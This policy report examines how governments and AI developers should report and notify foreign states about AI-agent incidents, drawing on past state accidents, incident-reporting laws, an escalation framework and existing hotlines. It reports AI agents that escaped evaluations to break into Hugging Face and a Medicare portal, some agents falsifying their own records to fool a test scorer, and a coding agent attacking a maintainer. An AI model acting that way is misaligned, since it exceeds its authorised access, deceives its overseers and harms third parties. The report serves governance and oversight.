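On April 1, 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its 24 crew members. Each government said the other's aircraft had caused the collision. China demanded an apology, but the United States maintained that it had nothing to apologise for.

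The two governments ended the stand-off with a letter that the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, delivered on April 11. He wrote that the Americans were "very sorry" for the loss of Wang and "very sorry" that their plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not accept blame for the collision, and he noted that the full picture was still unclear. The Chinese government translated "very sorry" with a phrase close to a formal apology, while American officials told the American public that they had not apologised. China let the crew leave the next day.

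The negotiators never settled whose account of the collision was true. The letter allowed them to deal with the urgent problem of the detained crew and leave the cause for later talks. China returned the aircraft in pieces in July, after having three months to examine its equipment. It asked for about $1 million for its expenses and refused the United States' offer of $34,567.

### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, attackers hid malicious software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself through company networks and wiped computers far beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and a hospital group in Pennsylvania lost access to some of its systems. Even Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, reported an attack on its servers that day. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed to *Wired* an official estimate of more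 than $10 billion in total damage. The software displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files, so the demand mainly made a destructive attack look like an ordinary crime.

In February 2018, almost eight months later, Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military. Russia denied involvement, expressed no regret and paid nothing. The United States imposed sanctions in 2018, and the European Union did so in 2020. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers.

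Outsiders do not know how much of the damage abroad the attackers wanted or expected. Russia might have been able to say truthfully that it never meant to harm a Danish shipping company or an American hospital, but it would have had to admit the attack on Ukraine. A state whose secret operation causes unintended harm has a strong reason to say nothing, even about harm it regrets. The same would apply to an intelligence service whose AI agent strayed from a telephone company's network into a hospital's.

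### What early admission, evidence and payment achieved

The cases differ most clearly in how quickly the state spoke and whether it first said something false.

| Case | When the state spoke | What it offered as proof | Was it believed? | What it paid | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Same day, with wrong details | Navy investigation with ship's data | Not by Iran | $61.8 million, without liability | Court case, settled after almost eight years |
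| Belgrade, 1999 | Next day | Briefing with maps and photographs | Not publicly by China | $4.5 million paid and $28 million agreed in 1999 | Riots, suspended talks, then a trade deal |
| Hainan, 2001 | Letter of regret after ten days | Its own account of the collision | Cause still disputed | $34,567 offered and refused | Crew released |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Denial only | Nothing | Britain and the US rejected the denial | Nothing | Sanctions and criminal charges |
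| Flight 752, 2020 | Three days, after denials | Its own investigation; recorders read in France | In part | $150,000 per victim offered | Trials in Iran and a case at the world court |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Two days | Brief statement; internal inquiry | In part | No known payment | No retaliation and no new agreement |

Early admission did not persuade China or Iran that the harm was unintended, but it spared the United States a separate dispute over a cover-up. By contrast, Iran's three days of denial became part of the case against it, and one of Pakistan's seven questions was about India's two days of silence. Responding quickly also led to errors. The United States corrected its account of flight 655, and Pickering admitted that some early American statements about Belgrade had been "confused and contradictory". A government can limit such errors by admitting the act at once and leaving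 the cause open, as Prueher did in his letter about Hainan.

Evidence from the responsible state persuaded its rivals less than its detail might suggest. Pickering's account included many embarrassing admissions, but the Chinese government could not check most of them. Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry because it had the same problem with India's account. India refused, but an inquiry would have exposed secrets about one of its main missiles, so the refusal is weak evidence that the launch was deliberate.

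Payment worked best as a way to end disputes when the parties could not agree on the facts. The United States and Iran never agreed on why the *Vincennes* fired, and China accepted American payment while rejecting the American explanation. The paying government avoided setting a legal precedent by denying liability, as the Soviet Union did when it paid Canada after its nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 crashed there in 1978. Agreement on the amount mattered more than its size. Iran offered the families of flight 752's victims as much as the United States had paid for some of the victims of flight 655, but it set the figure alone and the dispute continued.

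Punishing individuals achieved little. China considered the CIA's penalties too light, and Pakistan thought India was using three officers to protect the institution.

### Why restraint may have had other causes

Six cases are too few to show that any of these measures prevented a war. They are also the ones people remember and study as accidents. If a misunderstanding had led to a war, historians might list it as a cause of that war rather than as a claim of accident. Accidents that two governments settled quietly are also missing, and in some of those the affected state may have believed the explanation immediately.

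Each affected state also had its own reasons for restraint. China in 1999 was far weaker than the United States and wanted to join the World Trade Organization. In 2022, India and Pakistan had a ceasefire that was holding, and the missile carried no warhead. Sameer Lalwani, writing for the U.S. Institute of Peace, warns that the same launch during the two countries' 2019 crisis could have been catastrophic. India had reportedly aimed missiles at Pakistan then, so an incoming one would have looked like the start of an attack. Even if India had acted after a 2019 launch exactly as it did in 2022, the result could have been very different.

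It is also hard to tell from a government's public statements what it believes. Chinese leaders may have privately accepted that the bombing was a mistake but found it useful to reject that explanation, since doing so satisfied an angry public and put pressure on Washington to pay. Pakistan's military, by contrast, may have suspected more than it said. Neither government retaliated militarily, which mattered more to the other side than whether they publicly called it honest.

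### What carries over to a company's AI agent

The advice to admit the act first and explain the cause later applies at least as strongly when an AI agent causes the harm. The explanation of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face changed within a month, and India's explanation changed within six months. A payment without admission of liability should also work, and a company may find it easier to make than a government that needs its parliament's approval. The affected state may respond to "the agent did it" much as Pakistan responded to "individual human error", by asking why the organisation had no safeguard to catch the mistake.

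Other features of these cases apply less well to AI incidents. Bombs, missiles and a missing airliner are hard to overlook, and in every case except NotPetya the public knew within days whose forces were involved. Australia did not know that anyone had entered its Medicare portal until OpenAI wrote to it. None of the governments in the older cases disclosed harm that the other side had not noticed, so a developer that does this deserves to be believed more readily than India or Iran when it claims an accident.

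The harm in the earlier cases was also over quickly. India's air force had to make sure no second missile would launch, but the first had already landed. An AI agent may still be active while diplomats are talking, and other copies of it may be running elsewhere. An apology will be of little use until the affected state knows that the developer has stopped them all. That state may also have lost information that nobody can return, as the United States did when China examined its surveillance plane.

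In all six cases, a state's armed forces carried out the act or, with NotPetya, other governments attributed it to members of a state's armed forces. Washington and New Delhi could question and discipline their own officers and speak for the whole chain of command. When a private developer causes the harm, its government may have none of the relevant records and no authority over the engineers. But that government can point out that no soldier was involved, which the United States could not do after Belgrade.

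India could present the BrahMos launch as a one-off, but AI developers have already reported several incidents in a single year, and the same model may be running in thousands of places. After a second or third accident, the affected state can reasonably ask the home state what it did after the first.

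## When a developer must report and when a government must notify

India could tell Pakistan about the stray BrahMos missile because its own air force had launched it. When a private company's AI agent causes the harm, the developer has to report the incident to its own government before that government can notify the affected state.

### What developers must report

Several jurisdictions have reporting rules that could apply to an AI incident. Most of the deadlines below start when the company learns of the incident or of its system's part in it.

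| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 after a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, but a serious breach counts |
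| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, except for some deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the largest models, to a new state office | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Apparently much as in California |
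| China, cyber incident measures | Network operators, to the authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Yes, to networks, data or services |

None of these rules expressly requires a developer to tell a foreign victim or a foreign government.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run power grids. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2026 as its starting date. In July 2026, an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so Article 73 will probably have little effect before those dates. Even after them, a research agent that breaks into a hospital might not count as a high-risk system.

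Article 55 suits such an agent better, and has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. But the Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An agent that reads some program files and leaves may have caused none of these.

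The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, comes closest to covering the Medicare case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of reasonably suspecting that their model was involved. A breach in Australia may not count, since the Act exists mainly to protect people in the EU. The Act also excludes military and national security systems, so it would not cover most malfunctions of a state's own AI.

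California's law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest developers do. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, requires them to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
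- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage, materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under California's law, a developer must report an incident in which nobody was hurt only if the AI system used deception, and deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, because some of the agents falsified their own records during a test of hacking skills, not honesty. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not part of its controls or monitoring. The Medicare agent injured nobody, and there is no public evidence that it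 deceived OpenAI, so the law probably did not require a report.

Even if OpenAI had filed a report, it might have stayed with California's officials. They may send reports to the federal government but do not have to, and they must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law does not mention foreign governments. Its 24-hour rule leaves slightly more room for warning a foreign authority, since a developer must warn an "appropriate" authority with jurisdiction. If an agent endangered patients in B's hospital, that authority could arguably be B's police, but the developer would probably also comply by calling the police in California.

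New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The state office may share reports with other governmental entities at its discretion, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is less than the cost of two days of OpenAI's search of its old records.

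China relies on whoever runs the affected network to report incidents. Under measures that took effect on November 1, 2025, a Chinese hospital would have to report a sufficiently serious intrusion within hours, whatever the cause. But if a Chinese company's agent broke into a foreign hospital, the company might not have to report it under those measures, because its own network would be working normally. China's 2025 national emergency response plan includes AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for, but it organises the government's own response and does not require developers to report harm their agents cause abroad.

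Based on the public facts, none of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell any government about the Medicare breach. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because AI developers see most incidents first but have the least institutional incentive to report them.

### What governments must tell each other about other dangers

Governments accepted a duty to warn each other about nuclear accidents only after the Soviet Union failed to give such a warning in 1986. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, and the Soviet Union said nothing in public until the evening of April 28, after the fallout had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any country that is or may be physically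 affected. The state must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident, and promptly share any information it has that could limit the damage.

A state's duty to report a nuclear accident covers private companies' facilities as well as its own. It applies even if nobody has been hurt, provided that radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. If the state has not established the cause, it can give an assumed one. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but may do so voluntarily.

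For disease, governments notify the World Health Organization (WHO), which can then warn other countries. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a government has 24 hours to do so after assessing an event that may become an international emergency. It asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
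- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A government must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, whatever the answers. Gomez and colleagues point out that the government does not need to confirm the cause first or know whether the outbreak was natural or deliberate. The regulations do not penalize a government that stays silent, but the WHO can act on reports from other sources and ask the government to respond within 24 hours. A comparable body for AI could have questioned home states after Hugging Face announced its break-in, but OpenAI did not yet know the answer.

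A more general duty to notify appears in the articles on preventing transboundary harm, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 17, a state where an emergency begins should notify any state likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" available to it. The articles never became a treaty, and they apply only to activities that risk significant harm through their physical consequences. An agent that shut down a hospital's equipment might meet that test, but one that copied statistics from a web portal almost certainly would not.

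The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in essential sectors to report significant cyber incidents to their national authorities, which must inform other member states when an incident concerns more than one of them. The directive would cover some break-ins by AI agents, but it applies only within the EU, and the victims do the reporting.

Nothing equivalent exists for AI. Gomez and colleagues conclude that mandatory international rules specific to AI remain undeveloped. Governments have made voluntary commitments at a series of AI summits since 2023, but these set no thresholds at which anyone must act. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects complete improvisation to be too slow. It suggests preparing tools for particular kinds of crisis in advance, so that a response does not have to wait for a comprehensive treaty.

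Another weakness of a treaty modelled on the nuclear convention would be that the affected country may not notice the harm. The Swedes could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, so the Soviet government could not have kept the accident secret for long, but nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. A duty on governments to notify would not have helped in that case unless another law had first required OpenAI to report the breach.

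### Which incidents need an international response

A government that receives such reports has to decide which ones to pass on. Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for this decision. It ends in one of three outcomes: *escalate*, which calls for an international response; *alert*, which means sending other countries information or offering support; and *discard*, which means no international action. The assessor answers the criteria in order:

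1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If not, discard it.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field.
3. Has the AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene, correct the system or shut it down? If any answer is yes, escalate.
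4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assess their harm together.
5. Has harm in any one category reached the top two of five levels, severe or catastrophic? If so, escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in two or more jurisdictions, or is it spreading across borders in a way that needs international action? If so, escalate. Some spreading harm leads only to an alert.
7. Has the incident done irreversible harm with consequences for other countries? If so, escalate.
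8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe, caused by a fault that other systems may share? If so, send an alert. If not, discard it.

The framework's seventh criterion is irreversibility, which the assessor scores as a number, D, from 0 (everything can be restored) to 1 (nothing can). The assessor estimates D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring conditions in society. For example, an agent might have stopped doing damage (D near 0) even though its developer has permanently lost control of it (D = 1). Because nobody knows the true values in the first hours, the assessor uses the worst case that fits the evidence and revises it later.

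Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible factors and rejected intent as a criterion because it does not affect whether countries need to coordinate and because an assessor can rarely establish it early. A home state that followed this approach could notify B of the hospital break-in on the first day, without waiting to find out whether somebody had ordered it.

The framework's designers then tried it on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation:

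- the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code;
- the mass production of sexualised images with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour;
- signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts among chatbot users;
- a set of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence;
- the seeding of the internet with Russian disinformation for AI models to learn from.

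Two incidents produced alerts. In one, security researchers got into a database of about 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

The other three were discarded. They were an alleged ricin plot in India, in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets; and a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had closed the school attacker's account for violent activity but had not alerted the police, because the activity did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk.

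Some of these results show how much the procedure depends on the assessor. Gomez and colleagues discarded the Israeli case under a military exclusion, although the second criterion contains no exclusions. Such an exclusion would also rule out the false intelligence report about the Chinese ship, however close it came to causing a confrontation. The paper attributes the escalation of the Grok images to the severity of their combined harm in one passage and to the harm crossing borders in another. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of risk.

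Gomez and colleagues' main finding is that existing rules miss incidents by waiting for confirmed harm. Under the model-theft heading of California's law, a developer must report the theft of a dangerous model only once it has led to death or injury. That harm may happen in another country, and the developer may never learn of it. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before anyone is hurt if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects.

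They also found that incidents are missed because rules that assess each event separately overlook harm that builds up across many small ones, and because legal definitions can be hard to apply quickly. For example, a developer's engineers cannot easily tell from their logs whether an agent has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

### The Medicare breach as a worked example

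Gomez and colleagues published the framework in April, two months before the Medicare breach. Suppose OpenAI had applied it on August 12, after its security team had documented what the agent did.

| Criterion | Likely answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI helped to cause it | Yes | OpenAI's own records |
| 2. In scope | Yes | Nothing in dispute |
| 3. Immediate danger | Probably no | Whether OpenAI could have stopped an agent it was not watching |
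| 4. Part of a pattern | Probably yes | Whether the Hugging Face attack had the same cause |
| 5. Severe harm | No | How to add up the harm from separate break-ins |
| 6. Harm across borders | Yes if counted with Hugging Face, otherwise no | The answer on the pattern |
| 7. Irreversible harm with effects abroad | Probably no | Whether the agent had reached sensitive data |
| 8. Severe near miss | Doubtful | How close the agent came to sensitive data |

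The third criterion can be read in two ways. OpenAI could presumably have shut the agent down in June, so it had not lost control in the usual sense. But the criterion is whether a developer lacks a *confirmed* ability to intervene, and OpenAI did not notice the breach for 54 days. A strict assessor could escalate on that basis alone.

If the assessor continued, the outcome would depend mostly on whether the incidents formed a pattern. They appear to share a cause, since OpenAI's agents had broken out of evaluations in both cases. The framework suggests a window of roughly 30 days for incidents with a common technical cause, such as the same model, and 60 days for those that share a way of using AI. The attack on Hugging Face began 23 days after the Medicare access, which is within the shorter window. Counting back from August 12, however, the attack had ended exactly 30 days earlier, at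 the limit of that window.

If the incidents belong together, they caused harm in both the United States and Australia, and the sixth criterion leads to escalation. Taken alone, the Medicare breach harmed only one country. The criterion depends on where harm occurred, not where the agent ran, so a foreign agent harming a single country is not enough. This is a serious gap when an agent from country A breaks into a hospital in country B. The criterion would cover that incident while the agent was still doing damage and only someone in A could stop it, but perhaps not after the agent had finished.

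An assessor would then apply the last criterion to the breach. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. If the assessor thought the agent might easily have reached the records, they would send an alert, because other companies' agents had also broken out of tests. They would discard the case if they thought the agent had never come close to reaching the records.

All three outcomes are therefore defensible. Escalation fits the pattern of that summer but seems excessive for a breach that Australian ministers called minor. An alert would have been the most sensible choice. If OpenAI had sent one to Canberra on August 12, Australia would have known 29 days earlier. However, Gomez and colleagues leave open which institutions should be responsible, so OpenAI could not have used the framework to determine where to send the alert.

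### How low to set the threshold

A low threshold produces many alerts. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. If governments had notified each other of every incident in 2024, they would have sent about 22 alerts a day. Most incidents do not need an alert, and a rule limited to those with a foreign victim would probably produce far fewer. For cyber incidents, the same report cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which counted 11,079 in the year to June 2024, of which 322, or about 3 percent, affected several member states.

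Too many warnings also make each one easier to ignore. Services Australia treated OpenAI's email as a routine tip about a security flaw, and an agency that received dozens of such messages a week would be even more likely to treat one that way. Gomez and colleagues warn that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and reduce confidence in the process, but that waiting for better evidence can let avoidable harm spread.

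The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to a low threshold. A report may describe a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired, and other readers could exploit it. It may also show a rival government what an unreleased model can do. California and New York partly address this problem by exempting reports from public disclosure, and the nuclear convention lets a state provide information in confidence. A first warning can also be short. The victim needs to know which system the agent entered, when, and whether it is still there, but not how the developer built the agent.

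If the reporting threshold is high, the affected state may not be told until the harm is severe. A hospital that could still disconnect its machines needs a warning before the harm reaches California's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even a 15-day deadline is far too long if the agent is still active.

Developers and governments can use different thresholds for different recipients. A developer could be required to warn the victim and the victim's national cybersecurity agency whenever its agent enters a system without permission, even if it has done no harm. OpenAI's warning to New South Wales suggests that developers could meet a deadline of about two days after detecting the intrusion. Governments could reserve messages between foreign ministries for incidents that cause severe harm, involve a loss of control or affect a target such as a military network,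 where the other side might suspect an attack. Researchers have proposed similar thresholds for the United States and China.

Such a rule would still depend on someone reading the warning promptly, which Services Australia failed to do with OpenAI's email.

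## Existing emergency channels between governments

Some governments already have channels that staff monitor day and night so that they see urgent warnings quickly. They set these up for incidents involving nuclear weapons, ships, aircraft and computer attacks. None of the channels in the table was designed for AI incidents, but most could carry a warning about one.

| Channel | Who is at each end | What they can send | How fast it works |
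|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline (1963) | Staff serving the two presidents | Any urgent message, including notice of a nuclear accident | Minutes |
| Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | US and Russian navies, through naval attachés | Facts about collisions and dangerous manoeuvres | No fixed time; yearly review meetings |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | US State Department and Russian defence ministry | Notices under arms control agreements; since 2013, also messages about cyber incidents | Minutes, day or night |
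| Beijing–Washington hotline (1998) | Offices of the two presidents | Any urgent message | At once, if the other side answers |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (1998) | US and Chinese officers | Safety concerns at sea and in the air | Scheduled meetings |
| Defense Telephone Link (2008) | US and Chinese defence ministries | Military matters | 48 hours' notice for a call |
| OSCE cyber contacts (from 2013) | Policy and technical officials in Europe, North America and Central Asia | Messages about cyber incidents | No fixed time |
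| UN directory (2024) | Diplomatic and technical contacts in 125 states | Messages about cyber incidents | No fixed time |
| Contacts between national computer emergency teams | Technical staff | Addresses, malware samples and other evidence | Hours, if the teams know each other |

### Lines for nuclear and naval accidents

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union comes closest to covering an AI accident. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Neither has to establish the cause first. Each must also notify the other if it detects signs of interference with its missile warning systems that could create such a risk. The agreement is still in force between the United States and Russia, which would use the hotline for urgent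 notices.

If an American company's agent got into the network behind Russia's missile warning radars and Russia detected the interference, Russia would have to tell the United States. The United States would have no clear duty to tell Russia, since no American nuclear weapon was involved, although it could choose to. For an AI accident, a duty on the developer's home state would be more useful, because the developer can explain what the agent was doing.

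The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 followed years in which American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed one another and sometimes collided. It bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships and sets signals for announcing manoeuvres. The two navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet to review them. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut many other contacts. One likely reason is that the talks were between naval officers and mostly out of public view.

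The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle routine traffic, such as notices of missile launches, in standard formats. Their staff do not negotiate. Karson and Koh note that a State Department official heads the American center and that the deputy is a senior military officer. Because the centers exchange messages routinely, both sides find out quickly if the line is broken. In November 2024, Washington received a notice through this channel shortly before Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice was valuable, even though relations were very poor, because the missile could have carried a nuclear warhead.

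In 2013, the United States and Russia extended the system to cyber incidents. They agreed that their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data, that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal enquiries about incidents, and that a secure telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The best-known use came on October 31, 2016, when the Obama administration sent a warning through the centers about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but it is hard to say whether it changed anything. Russia has consistently denied interfering, and the channel cannot ensure that either government is truthful.

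### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China have fewer channels, and those channels have a worse record. Beijing did not answer calls on the presidential hotline after the Belgrade bombing in 1999. Karson and Koh report that it also left calls unanswered after the Hainan collision in 2001.

The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, so it works more like an appointment system than a hotline. China did not use it when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several other military talks, including meetings under the Maritime Consultative Agreement. Karson and Koh conclude that these cancellations made the link effectively unusable.

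The link went unused again in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but Beijing declined, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. China said the balloon was a civilian research craft that had accidentally blown off course, and a call would have been a chance to offer evidence. Beijing apparently cared more about showing its anger than about making its explanation more convincing.

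The Maritime Consultative Agreement provides for meetings about safety at sea and in the air, not for emergency calls. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that it shows Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in the meetings. The agreement's history only partly supports this, because China cancelled the talks in 2022 and they did not resume until April 2024. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting this forum and the telephone link to cover military AI in the physical world, including drones and robotic ships.

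After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said the Chinese and US militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. An improved military line would help most if an AI system got into a military network, because the existing cyber contacts are mainly civilian.

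### Contacts for cyber incidents

Most cyber channels are confidence-building measures, agreed practices that lower the risk of one state misreading another. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia but not China or Australia, was the first regional body to adopt such measures for cyberspace and now has 16. One of them asks each state to name policy and technical contacts. These contacts met in Vienna in June 2026 for the sixth year in a row, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript of a meeting in July.

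The UN has a worldwide directory of government contacts for ICT security. States can nominate diplomatic contacts, technical contacts or both, and these can be offices or named individuals, according to the UN OEWG's *Letter from OEWG Chair 28 February 2023* (2023). Participation is voluntary, and the UN's disarmament office manages the directory. When it opened in May 2024, 92 states had signed up, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). In July 2026, Russia, which proposed the directory, put the figure at 125, about two-thirds of the UN's members.

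The disarmament office checks the list with "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer a test message, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR 2023). Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* reports that the office also planned a simulation exercise for early 2025. The office planned a second for the autumn of 2026. The Dominican Republic has asked for the response times to be shared and has warned that a listed contact may not be someone who can answer at any hour of any day.

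States that have used the directory disagree about why it sometimes fails. At the July meeting, Russia complained of "dead contacts", contacts with no authority to cooperate, and governments that ignored its requests for political reasons. Germany, by contrast, said it had received repeated, identical messages from a state it did not name, had answered in good faith and suggested another authority to contact, and then got the same request again. A government that sends a warning and hears nothing therefore can't tell whether the contact has changed jobs, is overwhelmed or has orders not to reply. Among small states, Vanuatu said that the same handful of officials operate all of its channels, and Kiribati said that every message takes up the time of the team that defends its networks.

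The United Kingdom told the United Nations meeting that a state may decide not to use the directory if an intrusion is clearly part of a deliberate state-sponsored campaign. This is reasonable when the state knows the intrusion is deliberate. But if state B finds an AI agent from state A in a hospital's network and wrongly assumes a campaign, it will skip a call that might have shown that the intrusion was an accident.

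Diplomats from several countries were more confident about direct contacts between national computer emergency teams. Germany called these "practical and tested". The Dominican Republic said direct technical help from other countries was crucial during a ransomware attack on essential public services in its region. It described confidence-building measures as tools of preventive diplomacy that do not necessarily work in real time. Tonga said established relationships brought rapid help when its health system was attacked in 2025, and later allowed it to publicly attribute the attack jointly with Australia and New Zealand. Both cases involved attackers, so the countries that helped did not need to reassure the victims about their own intentions.

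### The UN's new permanent forum

In 2026, the UN replaced a series of temporary working groups on cybersecurity with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Its first session, in March, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. States adopted the agenda when they met again from July 20 to 24, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Australia and Egypt now lead a group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead one on helping states build up their defences. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, scheduled the groups' first meetings for December 7 to 11.

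The mechanism is a forum for negotiation and does not respond to incidents. In the July debate, delegates said AI helps attackers find weaknesses, write convincing phishing messages and work faster. On July 21, while they were still discussing threats, OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Some delegations asked that the mechanism not duplicate other UN work on AI. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* adds that the United States and Israel had already opposed discussing AI threats in detail, which they considered outside the mandate of both the old working group and the new mechanism.

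The mechanism also lacks many of the people who would handle an AI incident. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, and that Russia alone objected to 43. A single state can block an organisation without giving a reason. Incident responders and security companies were among those excluded.

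### The network of AI institutes

Government AI institutes employ people who test advanced models, so they might be a natural place to send a warning about an agent. Ten of them have belonged since 2024 to an international network that does not include China. The members are from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

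The UK coordinates the network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects a change of focus. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, they compared testing tools and discussed how to evaluate AI agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable.

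The network has announced no emergency function. It has no public duty desk, no procedure for reporting incidents and no stated role in passing warnings between governments. Its work could still reduce the number of incidents, because several of the agents that escaped in 2026 did so during tests, and the members next plan to evaluate what agents can do. Through the network, officials in different countries also know whom to telephone. In September 2026, however, news of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from Services Australia's inbox to Australia's own AI Safety Institute, so membership of the network did not give the institute an early warning.

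### One warning to Canberra, one to Beijing

Suppose that at 9 a.m. in Washington on a Monday in December, an American developer tells the US government that its AI agent is inside a foreign hospital's network and that it may not have found every copy. It is 1 a.m. on Tuesday in Canberra and 10 p.m. on Monday in Beijing.

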